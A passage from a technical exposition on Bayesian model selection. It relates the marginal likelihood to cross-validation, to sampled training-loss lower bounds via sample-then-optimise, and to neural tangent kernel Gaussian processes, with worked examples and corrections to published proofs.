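Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, point out another limitation of online-to-batch conversion: for a large class of predictors, low regret against the best parameter setting may be statistically impossible or require too much computation. They connect the two routes through an imaginary game. In each round, a player picks a distribution over parameter settings, and the penalty is the loss on the next data point minus the risk. No strategy can get a penalty below zero on average, because each data point is fresh. If some strategy has low regret against always playing the finished posterior, then the posterior's training loss cannot be far below its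 risk. The proof only requires that such a strategy exists, so nobody has to run it. A standard strategy with exponential weights gives McAllester's bound.

### Averaging over every training and test split

Leave-$p$-out cross-validation repeats the hold-out test for every possible choice of $p$ held-out points. Let $S_p$ be the resulting average log predictive probability per held-out point. Fong and Holmes prove that

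$$\log p(D \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S_p .$$

The log marginal likelihood is thus $n$ times the average cross-validation score over all sizes of the held-out set.

The proof averages the chain rule over all $n!$ orders of the data, which all give the same total. In position $i$, each point appears equally often after each possible set of $i-1$ others, so the average for that position is the leave-$p$-out score with $p = n - i + 1$. For the observations 2 and 1, leaving one out gives an average loss of 1.4967 and leaving both out gives 1.8905, which again add up to 3.3872. With 100 data points there are about $10^{30}$ possible held-out sets, but a single integral gives the sum of the leave-$p$-out scores. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* (Porta Mana, 2019) gives a parallel result that uses leave-one-out scores on all subsets of the data.

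Mattei rightly concludes that the marginal likelihood can be seen as a measure of out-of-sample performance, but it measures performance across all training sizes, most of them much smaller than the full dataset. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the term $S_1$, which is closest to the situation of someone about to use the fitted model.

The small training sets are useful because complex models tend to overfit them and so receive lower scores. Fong and Holmes cite a result that leave-one-out cross-validation may fail to find the true linear model even with unlimited data, and that cross-validation must hold out nearly all of the data as the sample grows in order to find it. Van Erven and colleagues explain that Bayes factors usually identify the true model if it is among the candidates, while leave-one-out often does not but typically predicts better, especially when every candidate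 is only an approximation.

The term $S_n$ uses no training data, so it scores only the prior's predictions. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They tested the consequences on 100 points scattered around a straight line, comparing constant, linear and quadratic models. The table shows the log marginal likelihoods for three prior variances on the slope and the quadratic coefficient.

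| Prior variance | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

The data are the same in every row, but the Bayes factor favours the line over the constant by about 26 to 1 with the smallest prior variance and the constant over the line by about 7 to 1 with the largest. A still larger variance would increase the odds for the constant without limit. When Fong and Holmes left out the scores from the smallest training sets, the line ranked first under all three priors.

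## How do sampled training losses bound the marginal likelihood in linear models?

Each sequential prediction is a Bayesian model average, so computing its loss exactly requires integrating over all parameter settings, which is impossible for most models. Lyle and colleagues instead sample one or more parameter settings from the posterior given the earlier points and compute the log-likelihood of the next point under them. The sum of these log-likelihoods over the dataset is, on average, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. In Bayesian linear regression, gradient descent can produce the samples, and the bound then consists of losses from a training run.

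### Three ways to use the draws

Suppose that for each data point $d_i$ we have $k$ independent draws $w^i_1, \dots, w^i_k$ from the posterior $p(w \mid d_{<i})$. One can average their log-likelihoods, or average their likelihoods and then take the logarithm:

$$\hat{\mathcal L} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^k \log p(d_i \mid w^i_j), \qquad \hat{\mathcal L}_k = \sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(\frac1k \sum_{j=1}^k p(d_i \mid w^i_j)\Big).$$

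With one draw per point, the two are the same. Lyle and colleagues add an estimator for models whose predictions follow a normal distribution. It generates $k$ predictions of the next outcome, computes their mean and variance, and takes the log density of the observed outcome under a normal distribution with that mean and variance. We call this the fitted-Gaussian estimator, $\hat{\mathcal L}_S$.

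The proof for $\hat{\mathcal L}$ and $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ needs only Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the average of some logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. For a single draw,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid d_{<i})}\big[\log p(d_i \mid w)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid d_{<i})}\big[p(d_i \mid w)\big] = \log p(d_i \mid d_{<i}).$$

Summing over the data points gives the *sampled lower bound* $\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathcal L}] \le \log p(D)$. The average of $k$ likelihoods has the same expected value as one likelihood, so the same argument gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathcal L}_k] \le \log p(D)$.

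More draws make $\hat{\mathcal L}$ less noisy but do not change its expected value. For $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$, more draws also tighten the bound. An average of $k+1$ likelihoods equals the average of the $k+1$ averages formed by leaving out each likelihood in turn, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ cannot fall as $k$ grows.

These inequalities hold in expectation, so the estimate from a single run can exceed the log marginal likelihood. In the two-point example, drawing exactly $w = 2$ both times would give a total loss of 1.84, which is below the true negative log marginal likelihood of 3.72.

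### The exact size of the gap

Bayes' rule for one new point says that the ratio of the new posterior to the old one is $p(d_i \mid w) / p(d_i \mid d_{<i})$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the old posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid d_{<i})}\big[\log p(d_i \mid w)\big] = \log p(d_i \mid d_{<i}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid d_{<i}) \,\|\, p(w \mid d_{\le i})\big),$$

and therefore

$$\mathcal L = \log p(D) - \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid d_{<i}) \,\|\, p(w \mid d_{\le i})\big).$$

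The bound is loose where a data point changes the posterior a lot. By the earlier point-by-point identity, a draw from the posterior *after* the update errs in the other direction, so the exact loss always lies between the two. For the narrow prior with $t = 1$ and both observations equal to 2, the values are as follows (the last digits reflect rounding):

| | Draw after the update | Exact loss | Draw before the update | Gap to the sampled bound |
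|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | 1.6689 | 2.2655 | 3.4189 | 1.1534 |
| Second observation | 1.3078 | 1.4550 | 1.6689 | 0.2139 |
| Total | 2.9768 | 3.7205 | 5.0879 | 1.3674 |

The sampled lower bound is $-5.0879$, compared with a log marginal likelihood of $-3.7205$. Most of the gap comes from the first observation, when the samples are drawn from the prior.

Unlike the marginal likelihood, the sampled bound depends on the order of the data. If the observations are 2 and then 1, the expected total is 4.588. In the opposite order it is 4.213, but the exact total is 3.387 either way. This agrees with the theorem by Fong and Holmes on order-independent scores. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same data order for both or average over several orders.

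### The gap in Gaussian regression

In linear regression with normal noise, the gap has a simple formula. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance. Before point $i$ arrives, uncertainty about the parameters adds some variance to the model's prediction. Let $r$ be this added variance divided by $\sigma^2$, and let $e$ be the error of the mean prediction divided by $\sigma$. The Bayesian model average predicts with a variance of $\sigma^2(1 + r)$, so its loss is

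$$\tfrac12 \log 2\pi\sigma^2 + \tfrac12 \log(1 + r) + \frac{e^2}{2(1 + r)} .$$

A single draw predicts with variance $\sigma^2$, but its own mean is off-centre by a random amount. Its expected loss is $\frac12 \log 2\pi\sigma^2 + \frac12(e^2 + r)$. The difference is

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac12\Big[\, r - \log(1 + r) + \frac{e^2\, r}{1 + r} \,\Big].$$

In the example with $t = 1$, the first observation has $r = 1$ and $e = 2$, which gives $\frac12(1 - 0.6931 + 2) = 1.1534$. The second has $r = \frac12$ and $e = 1$, which gives 0.2139. Both match the table.

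With the diffuse prior ($t = 100$), the first observation has $r = 100$ and contributes 49.67 of the total gap of 49.82. The sampled bound is therefore $-54.33$, while the log marginal likelihood is $-4.51$. The true Bayes factor in favour of the narrow prior is 2.2, but treating the sampled bounds as log marginal likelihoods would give odds of more than $10^{21}$ to 1.

Maximizing the bound can also select the wrong model. For these two observations, the marginal likelihood is highest at prior variance $t = 3.5$, but the sampled bound is highest at $t \approx 0.83$. The bound peaks at a narrower prior because the expected loss of a single draw grows with $r$, while the exact loss grows only with $\log r$.

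In a blog post about their paper, Lyle and colleagues say that the bound penalizes poorly fitting models with overly peaked posteriors more than the log marginal likelihood does. But under the formula, a more peaked posterior has a smaller $r$, and therefore a smaller gap, for a given prediction error. A peaked posterior leads to a large gap only if the error is many times the noise level, so that the next data point still moves the posterior a long way.

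### An added penalty on large models

The gap adds to the Occam penalty that the marginal likelihood already contains. Suppose the data come from the model, with parameters drawn from its prior. Then $e^2$ averages $1 + r$. Compared with a predictor that uses the true parameters, the Bayesian model average has an extra loss of $\frac12 \log(1 + r)$ per point, and a single draw has an extra loss of $r$. Once the model has learned enough for $r$ to be small, $\frac12\log(1+r)$ is about $r/2$, so the sampled bound's penalty is about twice as large as the marginal likelihood's.

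For a model with $d$ parameters, $r$ is typically about $d/i$ by the $i$-th point. The exact penalty therefore grows like $\frac d2 \log n$, as in the coding results, and the sampled bound's penalty like $d \log n$. With 20 parameters and 10,000 data points, these terms are 92 and 184. If a larger model's improvement in fit lies between the two penalties, the marginal likelihood selects the larger model and the sampled bound selects the smaller one. A broad prior widens the gap between the penalties, because $r$ is large for the first few points.

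Averaging several draws inside the logarithm removes most of this gap. When $r$ is small, the gap of $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ is about $1/k$ of the single-draw gap, so with ten draws the penalty on late data points rises by about 10% instead of 100%.

### Models without noise

When the noise variance is very small, both $r$ and $e$ are very large. If we reduce the noise variance in the two-point example from 1 to 0.01 and keep the prior variance at 1, the exact loss on the first observation rises only from 2.27 to 2.90, because the prior accounts for most of the predictive variance. But the gap rises from 1.15 to 246, because a single draw now predicts an observation within a few tenths of its own value and is usually wrong.

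With no noise, a draw that misses the observed value gives it a density of zero, and the logarithm is minus infinity. Averaging over any finite number of draws does not help, since with probability one they all miss. The model average may still be a nondegenerate normal distribution, provided that the earlier data do not already determine the prediction. The fitted-Gaussian estimator is meant for this case because it uses the draws to estimate that distribution without evaluating the likelihood of any single draw.

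### A wrong proof of a correct bound

Lyle and colleagues prove that the fitted-Gaussian estimator is also a lower bound on average, but one step of the proof is wrong. The sample mean and sample variance of normal draws are independent, so the proof applies Jensen's inequality to the variance first and then to the mean. This requires the normal log density to be a concave function of each. As a function of the variance $v$, at a distance $\delta$ from the mean, it is

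$$-\tfrac12 \log 2\pi v - \frac{\delta^2}{2v},$$

and its second derivative is negative only if $v < 2\delta^2$. For an observation exactly at the mean, the function is convex everywhere, so Jensen's inequality points in the opposite direction. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis that revisits these results, repeats the step.

The conclusion is nevertheless true, as one can check by calculating the expected value directly. Let $z$ be the distance between the observed value and the predictive mean, in predictive standard deviations. The sample variance of $k$ normal draws follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom, for which the expected logarithm and the expected reciprocal are known. For four or more draws, the expected log density falls short of the exact one by

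$$\tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{k-1}{2}\big) - \log\tfrac{k-1}{2} + \frac{k-1}{k(k-3)} + \frac{2z^2}{k-3}\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first two terms together are negative, which is the effect that the published proof overlooks. But they are never below $-\frac{1}{k-1} - \frac{1}{3(k-1)^2}$, and the third term, which comes from misestimating the mean, is larger than $\frac{1}{k-2}$. The sum is therefore always positive. With two or three draws, the estimated variance is close to zero so often that the expected log density is minus infinity. The bound then holds but is useless.

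This formula also shows when the fitted-Gaussian estimator is worth using. The table gives the approximate gaps for the two-point example.

| Prior variance $t$ | One draw | $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ with 100 draws | $\hat{\mathcal L}_S$ with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 49.82 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

Lyle and colleagues report that the fitted-Gaussian estimator had the least bias when draws were limited. In this example, that is true for the diffuse prior but not for the narrow one. $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ does better when noise makes up much of the predictive variance, because it uses the known noise distribution exactly, while the fitted Gaussian estimates the total variance from the sample. When uncertainty about the parameters dominates, few draws come close to the observation, so fitting a distribution is more efficient.

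In a model with noise, each of the $k$ predictions must include its own freshly drawn noise term. If each prediction is only the mean for its parameter draw, the fitted variance is too small, and the estimator can exceed the log marginal likelihood even on average.

### Drawing from the posterior by training

So far the draws could have come from any source. The connection with training depends on *sample-then-optimise*, a method that turns a draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior by fitting it to the data.

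Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the version for noisy data. Suppose the model is $y_j = w^\top x_j + \varepsilon_j$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance $t$. Draw $\tilde w$ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each target to get $\tilde y_j$, and find the weights that minimise

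$$\sum_j (\tilde y_j - w^\top x_j)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t}\, \|w - \tilde w\|^2 .$$

This is ridge regression with two changes: the targets are noisy copies of the data, and the penalty pulls the weights towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs, the solution is

$$w = A^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top \tilde y + \frac1t\, \tilde w\Big), \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X + \frac1t I .$$

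The procedure's output is a linear function of normal variables, so it is also normal. Its mean is $A^{-1} X^\top y / \sigma^2$, which is the posterior mean. Its covariance is $A^{-1}\big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac1t I\big)A^{-1} = A^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. Each run with new random numbers therefore gives an exact, independent draw from the posterior.

In the two-point example with $t = 1$, the solution after one observation is the average of $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde w$. Its mean is 1 and its variance is $\frac14(1 + 1) = \frac12$, matching the exact posterior. Leaving the target unperturbed, or pulling the solution towards zero instead of $\tilde w$, would reduce the variance to $\frac14$.

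Lyle and colleagues add the condition that the original targets contain no noise. This condition is unnecessary because the calculation treats the observed $y$ as fixed, and the posterior depends only on $y$ and the model's assumptions.

If the model itself has no noise and has more weights than data points, the procedure is even simpler. Alexander Matthews and colleagues showed in 2017 that one can draw the initial weights from the prior and run gradient descent on the plain squared error until it converges. Suppose there are two weights and a single data point with input $(1, 0)$. The data determine the first weight completely and say nothing about the second. Gradient descent moves the first weight to the correct value and leaves the second where it started, at a random draw from its prior, which is exactly what the posterior requires. (This works as stated if all weights have the same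 prior variance and are independent.)

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) also credits a 2010 paper by Papandreou and Yuille with treating posterior sampling as a perturbed optimisation problem. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that the method is equivalent to drawing a sample from the prior and adding a correction based on how badly that sample predicts the data. In inverse problems, where scientists infer a hidden cause from indirect measurements, a similar method is called "randomize-then-optimize". *Subspace Splitting Fast Sampling from Gaussian Posterior Distributions of Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) builds on it to sample without forming the posterior covariance matrix when there are fewer measurements than unknowns.

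All of these results depend on linearity. According to *Randomize-Then-Optimize* (2014), the optimised samples come directly from the posterior in linear problems, but in nonlinear problems one has to correct them by reweighting them or accepting only some of them. Osband and colleagues also apply their procedure to neural networks, but say that the results are no longer exact posterior draws.

### The algorithm

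Lyle and colleagues combine the sampled bound with sample-then-optimise. Their algorithm for one draw works as follows:

1. Draw initial weights from the prior, add random noise to all the targets, and set a running total to zero.
2. Use the current weights to predict the next data point, and add the squared error, divided by $2\sigma^2$, to the total. This error is measured against the original target, not the noisy copy.
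3. Include that point in the training set, and train to convergence on all points so far, with the penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial draw.
4. Return to step 2 until every point has contributed a loss.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is essential. Lyle and colleagues call the recorded values training losses, but each one is computed on a point before the weights are fitted to it. If the loss were recorded after the weights were fitted to the point, the total would estimate the column "Draw after the update" in the earlier table, which bounds the log marginal likelihood from above. A user could record both losses in the same run to bound the log marginal likelihood, on average, from both sides.

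Suppose that in one run of the two-point example with $t = 1$, the initial draw is 0.5 and the noisy targets are 2.3 and 1.6. The first recorded loss is $\frac12(0.5 - 2)^2 = 1.125$. Training on the first point moves the weight to $\frac12(2.3 + 0.5) = 1.4$, so the second recorded loss is $\frac12(1.4 - 2)^2 = 0.18$. The total is 1.305.

To estimate the sampled bound, we add the constant $\frac12\log 2\pi\sigma^2$ for each point and change the sign, which gives $-3.14$. This estimate, from a single run, is above the log marginal likelihood of $-3.72$, but the average over many runs is $-5.09$. The constant doesn't affect how models rank when they all assume the same noise variance. If the variances differ, comparing totals without the constant would unfairly favour models that assume a lot of noise.

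To compute $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ or fit the Gaussian, one trains $k$ copies in parallel, each with its own initial weights and noisy targets. The weights at successive steps of one copy are correlated because they share the same random numbers. This correlation affects how much the total varies from run to run, but not the bound, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected value of each term.

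The conference version of the algorithm is ambiguous about whether step 3 uses all the points so far or only the latest. Lyle's thesis makes clear that it uses all of them, which is necessary for the weights to be a draw from the posterior.

### What the procedure costs

In the worst case, the algorithm needs $n$ training runs to convergence, and $k$ times as many for an ensemble. Lyle and colleagues found that it takes less computation than this, because each run can start from the previous solution. If the model already fits well, adding a data point hardly changes the best weights. In a linear model, starting from the previous solution doesn't affect the result as long as the penalty is still measured from the initial draw, because gradient descent reaches the same minimum wherever it starts.

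Even so, if each of 10,000 steps needed only one pass over the data collected so far, the total work would equal about 5,000 passes over the full dataset, while ordinary training of the final model might need far fewer.

Most linear models also don't require sampling, because the log marginal likelihood has a closed-form formula. The time needed to compute it exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters or the number of observations, depending on which form of the formula is used. This is easy on any computer for 1,000 parameters but impractical for a million. The sampled bound may therefore be useful for very large linear models, but for smaller ones it is mainly useful for explaining the marginal likelihood in terms of training.

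In practice, gradient descent also stops before it reaches the minimum. Lyle and colleagues show that the resulting error in the log-likelihood is roughly proportional to the distance between the stopping point and the minimum. But weights that have not converged are not exact posterior draws, so the average is no longer strictly guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Three model selection tasks

A lower bound is useful for model selection only if it ranks models in roughly the same order as the quantity it bounds, and the theory doesn't guarantee this. Lyle and colleagues tested the ranking on three Bayesian linear regression tasks.

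The main task was to choose the number of input features. The data set had 30 points, with targets uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first 15 features were informative, each equal to the target plus standard normal noise, and the other 15 were pure noise. A single informative feature predicts the target poorly, because the noise has more than three times the target's standard deviation, but all 15 together predict it much better. Each model used the first $d$ features, with $d$ from 5 to 30, so the best model had $d = 15$.

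The log marginal likelihood, the sampled bound, $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$, and the fitted-Gaussian estimator all selected 15 features. The fitted-Gaussian estimator and $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ were closer to the true log marginal likelihood than the sampled bound was.

The second task again used synthetic data, but the models had different prior variances on the weights. The third task used images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset. Its models were regressions on random Fourier features, which are cosine waves applied to random combinations of the pixels. The models differed in the frequency of these waves, and higher frequencies allow the fitted function to vary more rapidly as the image changes. In both tasks, the estimators again selected the same model as the marginal likelihood.

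Lyle and colleagues also varied $k$ in the feature task. The gap between $\hat{\mathcal L}_k$ and the log marginal likelihood shrank as $k$ grew, both for exact posterior draws and for draws from gradient descent with a fixed step size. The gap was slightly smaller for the exact draws, as one would expect if gradient descent had not fully converged.

These results show that the extra penalty doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong. However, Lyle and colleagues say the marginal likelihood has a clear peak on these tasks, a "nice 'Occam's Hill'". When the peak is clear, a bound with a somewhat different penalty will often still peak in the same place. The peak is much flatter in the two-point example, where the preferred prior variances are 3.5 and 0.83. There, the marginal likelihood changes by a factor of only 1.4 between $t = 1$ and $t = 3.5$. The experiments don't show how often the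 bound would choose wrongly between models this close.

### Weights in a combination of models

The sampled bound $\mathcal L$ is also related to the weights models receive when we combine their predictions. Suppose several Bayesian linear regression models learn from the same data, one point at a time, and each predicts the next point using a single draw from its current posterior. We then choose the weighted sum of these predictions that minimizes expected squared error against the targets. Proposition 3.5 of Lyle and colleagues states that, under certain conditions, the model with the largest weight is the one with the highest $\mathcal L$.

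The proof splits each model's predictions into a part parallel to the targets and a remainder. Write the list of targets as a vector $y$ and the predictions of model $j$ as $\alpha y + \epsilon_j$. The conditions are that $\alpha$ is positive and the same for every model, and that the remainders $\epsilon_j$ are uncorrelated with $y$ and with each other. If $s_j^2$ is the expected squared length of $\epsilon_j$, a combination with weights $a_j$ has an expected squared error of

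$$\Big(1 - \alpha \sum_j a_j\Big)^2 \|y\|^2 + \sum_j a_j^2 s_j^2 .$$

For any fixed sum of the weights, the second term is lowest when each $a_j$ is proportional to $1/s_j^2$. The largest weight therefore goes to the model with the smallest remainder. On its own, model $j$ has an expected squared error of $(1 - \alpha)^2 \|y\|^2 + s_j^2$. If all the models assume the same noise variance, the one with the smallest remainder also has the highest sampled bound. (The conference paper leaves out the square on $a_j$ in one step of the proof, and Lyle's thesis restores it.)

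The result links model selection to *magnitude pruning*, which simplifies a combination by deleting the components with the smallest weights. Keeping only the model with the largest weight selects the same model as the sampled bound.

Both conditions are restrictive. If one model's predictions are always a tenth of the targets, the best combination may multiply them by ten, so the weight reflects their scale rather than their quality. Bayesian models that learn at different speeds will usually differ in scale too, because with a prior centred on zero, a model's predictions start at zero on average and move towards the targets as it learns. In the two-point example, the expected inner product of predictions and targets is 2 for the narrow prior and 3.96 for the diffuse one, so the proposition does not cover this pair.

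The condition on the remainders excludes models whose errors cancel. Suppose one model has a remainder of length 1, and two others have remainders of length 1.5 in opposite directions. The average of those two has no remainder, so they get all the weight and the first model, the best individually, gets none.

Lyle and colleagues checked the claim on the same three tasks, where the conditions hold only approximately. The model with the highest marginal likelihood again had the largest weight. When they instead fitted the weights to predictions from the final posteriors, which had already used all the data, the weights favoured the model with the best training fit. Weights fitted to predictions from the priors tended to favour models with small predictions. Neither variant ranked the models consistently with the marginal likelihood, and in the prior-variance task the two showed opposite trends.

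## Does the bound hold for infinitely wide neural networks?

The sampled lower bound holds in the limit of infinite width, provided that one changes the function the network starts from. Sample-then-optimise requires predictions that are linear in the parameters. A neural network's predictions are not, but the wider its hidden layers are, the more it behaves like a linear model under gradient descent. The bound is on the marginal likelihood of a particular Gaussian process, which differs from the Bayesian version of the same network.

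### Why a wide network trains like a linear model

Let $f(x, \theta)$ be a network's output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$. Near the random initial weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(x, \theta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, with the gradients as fixed features. The approximation is good only while the weights stay close to their starting values. In a wide network they do, because each of the many weights has to move only a little to change the output as much as needed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that a wide network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training if the learning rate is small enough. The difference between them is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the width.

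Under the squared loss, training depends on the inputs only through the *neural tangent kernel*,

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta_0),$$

which measures how much a gradient step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that at infinite width this kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. With a single training point $(x_1, y_1)$, gradient descent ends at

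$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x, x_1)}{\Theta(x_1, x_1)}\,\big(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the initial function. Training removes the whole error at $x_1$ and shifts the output elsewhere in proportion to the kernel. With more training points, the inverse of a matrix of kernel values replaces the division.

### Two Gaussian processes

The network's output at initialisation is a sum over many hidden units with random weights, so at infinite width its values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The initial function is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and some covariance $K(x, x')$, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). The NNGP is the prior over functions that results from using the initialisation distribution as the prior on the weights.

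The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ is also a valid covariance, so it defines another Gaussian process, the NTK process. In the usual scaling, $K$ is the part of $\Theta$ that comes from the last layer's weights, and $\Theta - K$ comes from the earlier layers.

One example is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The network is scaled so that its initial outputs have variance 1. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, $K$ is 1 for each input with itself and 0.609 between the two. The corresponding values of $\Theta$ are 2 and 0.942.

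### Why ordinary training gives no posterior draw

Suppose we train this network on the first input, with target $y$ and no noise, then use it to predict the output at the second. Repeating this from many random initializations gives a distribution of predictions, which we can compare with the posteriors of the two Gaussian processes.

| Distribution of the prediction | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
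| NNGP posterior | $0.61y$ | 0.63 |
| Ordinary training from random starts | $0.47y$ | 0.65 |
| NTK process posterior | $0.47y$ | 1.56 |

Ordinary training produces predictions with the same mean as the NTK process but much less variance. Lee and colleagues found that these predictions do not in general follow the posterior of any probabilistic model. Training only the last layer is one exception, since it gives exact draws from the NNGP posterior, but it leaves the earlier layers as random feature extractors.

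Sample-then-optimise works only if the covariance of the initial function matches the kernel that governs training. In linear regression with a suitable prior, the two match automatically because every weight contributes both to the initial function and to training. In the wide network, the covariance of the initial function includes only the last layer's contribution to the kernel, even though training changes the weights in all layers.

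He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, add the missing share by hand. They draw a second, independent set of initial weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result $\theta^*$. The network's prediction becomes

$$\tilde f(x, \theta) = f(x, \theta) + \delta(x), \qquad \delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)^\top \theta^* .$$

The function $\delta$ stays fixed during training, so it does not affect the gradients. At infinite width it is independent of $f_0$ and has covariance $\Theta - K$, so the new starting function is a draw from the NTK process. Training then turns this function into an exact posterior draw. In the example, the variance of the prediction rises from 0.65 to 1.56.

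For noisy data, He and colleagues perturbed the targets and penalised the distance from the initial weights, as in linear regression. They assumed that a wide network stays nearly linear under this penalty. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) later proved this assumption. Older proofs of near-linearity relied on the training error falling to zero, which the penalty prevents. The new proof instead shows that the gradient of the penalised loss decays exponentially.

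He et al. tested their method on 20 points from a one-dimensional curve, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Of the ensembles they compared, only those made of the modified networks reproduced the predictive variance of the exact NTK posterior.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation. It subtracts the network's initial output from its predictions, so a single training run gives the mean of the NTK posterior. However, the losses of the posterior mean don't bound the marginal likelihood in either direction. In the two-point example with $t = 1$, the mean's loss is 2.92 on the first observation, above the exact value of 2.27, and 1.42 on the second, below the exact value of 1.46.

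### Whose marginal likelihood the losses bound

Corollary 3.4 of Lyle and colleagues combines He and colleagues' result with the sampled lower bound. Let $M_\Theta$ be the model with the NTK process as its prior and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $f^i$ be the modified network after training to convergence on the points before the $i$-th. Then

$$\log p(D \mid M_\Theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y_i \mid f^i(x_i))\big] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i - f^i(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac n2 \log 2\pi\sigma^2 .$$

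The conference paper omits the logarithm on the left and the sum in the middle. Without the logarithm, the inequality between the two ends is still true but nearly useless, because any positive number exceeds its logarithm. Lyle's thesis restores the logarithm but not the sum.

The bound does not apply to the marginal likelihood of the infinitely wide Bayesian network, whose prior is the NNGP. For a single observation of 2 with noise variance 1, the negative log marginal likelihood is 2.27 under the NNGP in the example and 2.13 under the NTK process. A Bayesian network of finite width has a different value from both.

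Without the added function $\delta$, the inequality can fail. For example, if the only observation is 0 and the noise variance is again 1, the exact loss under the NTK process is $\frac12\log 3 \approx 0.55$, leaving out the constant $\frac12 \log 2\pi$. An ordinary initial network has an expected loss of 0.5, which is below the exact loss and so violates the bound. The modified network has an expected loss of 1, which satisfies it.

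### Convolutional and fully connected kernels on MNIST

Lyle and colleagues used the bound to compare two architectures on MNIST digits, treating the labels as regression targets. One model had the tangent kernel of a fully connected network, and the other had the tangent kernel of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. For each image added to the data, they plotted the change in the sampled bound, which is the negative of the expected loss on that image.

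The bound fell consistently with each new image under the fully connected kernel. Under the convolutional kernel, the drops were much smaller from the start and shrank further with more images, so the convolutional model finished with the higher bound. The exact log marginal likelihood gave similar curves and, according to Lyle's thesis, also favoured the convolutional model.

The shrinking drops show that earlier images helped the convolutional model predict later ones. Its lower loss on the first image is little evidence of learning, because that loss depends only on the prior. The comparison covers one pair of architectures on a task where convolution was already known to work well, so it is more a check of the estimator than evidence about model selection in general.

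Lyle's thesis adds a test on a toy regression problem, using fully connected networks with different prior variances. The estimates stayed below the true log marginal likelihood and came closer to it as the number of samples grew.

### The labels and the inverse kernel

Another connection between training speed and the marginal likelihood comes from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They studied wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, starting from small random weights and training only the first layer. Let $H$ be the matrix of tangent-kernel values between the $n$ training inputs, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and eigenvectors $v_j$, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. After $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the training loss is approximately

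$$\frac12 \sum_{j=1}^n (1 - \eta\lambda_j)^{2k}\, (v_j^\top y)^2 .$$

Training is fast if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. A related quantity, $y^\top H^{-1} y$, also appears in their bound on the trained network's error. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, the expected loss on new data is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}}$$

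plus a small term, with high probability. The proof uses the fact that the weights move a total distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1} y}$, so a small value confines the trained network to a small set of functions around the start. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports a similar bound by Cao and Gu for deep networks, with an additional factor for the depth.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, $H$ has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of 1/6. The table compares equal labels with opposite labels, using a learning rate of 0.1.

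| Labels | $y^\top H^{-1} y$ | Distance moved | Steps until 1% of the initial error is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 67 |
| 1 and −1 | 6 | 2.45 | 136 |

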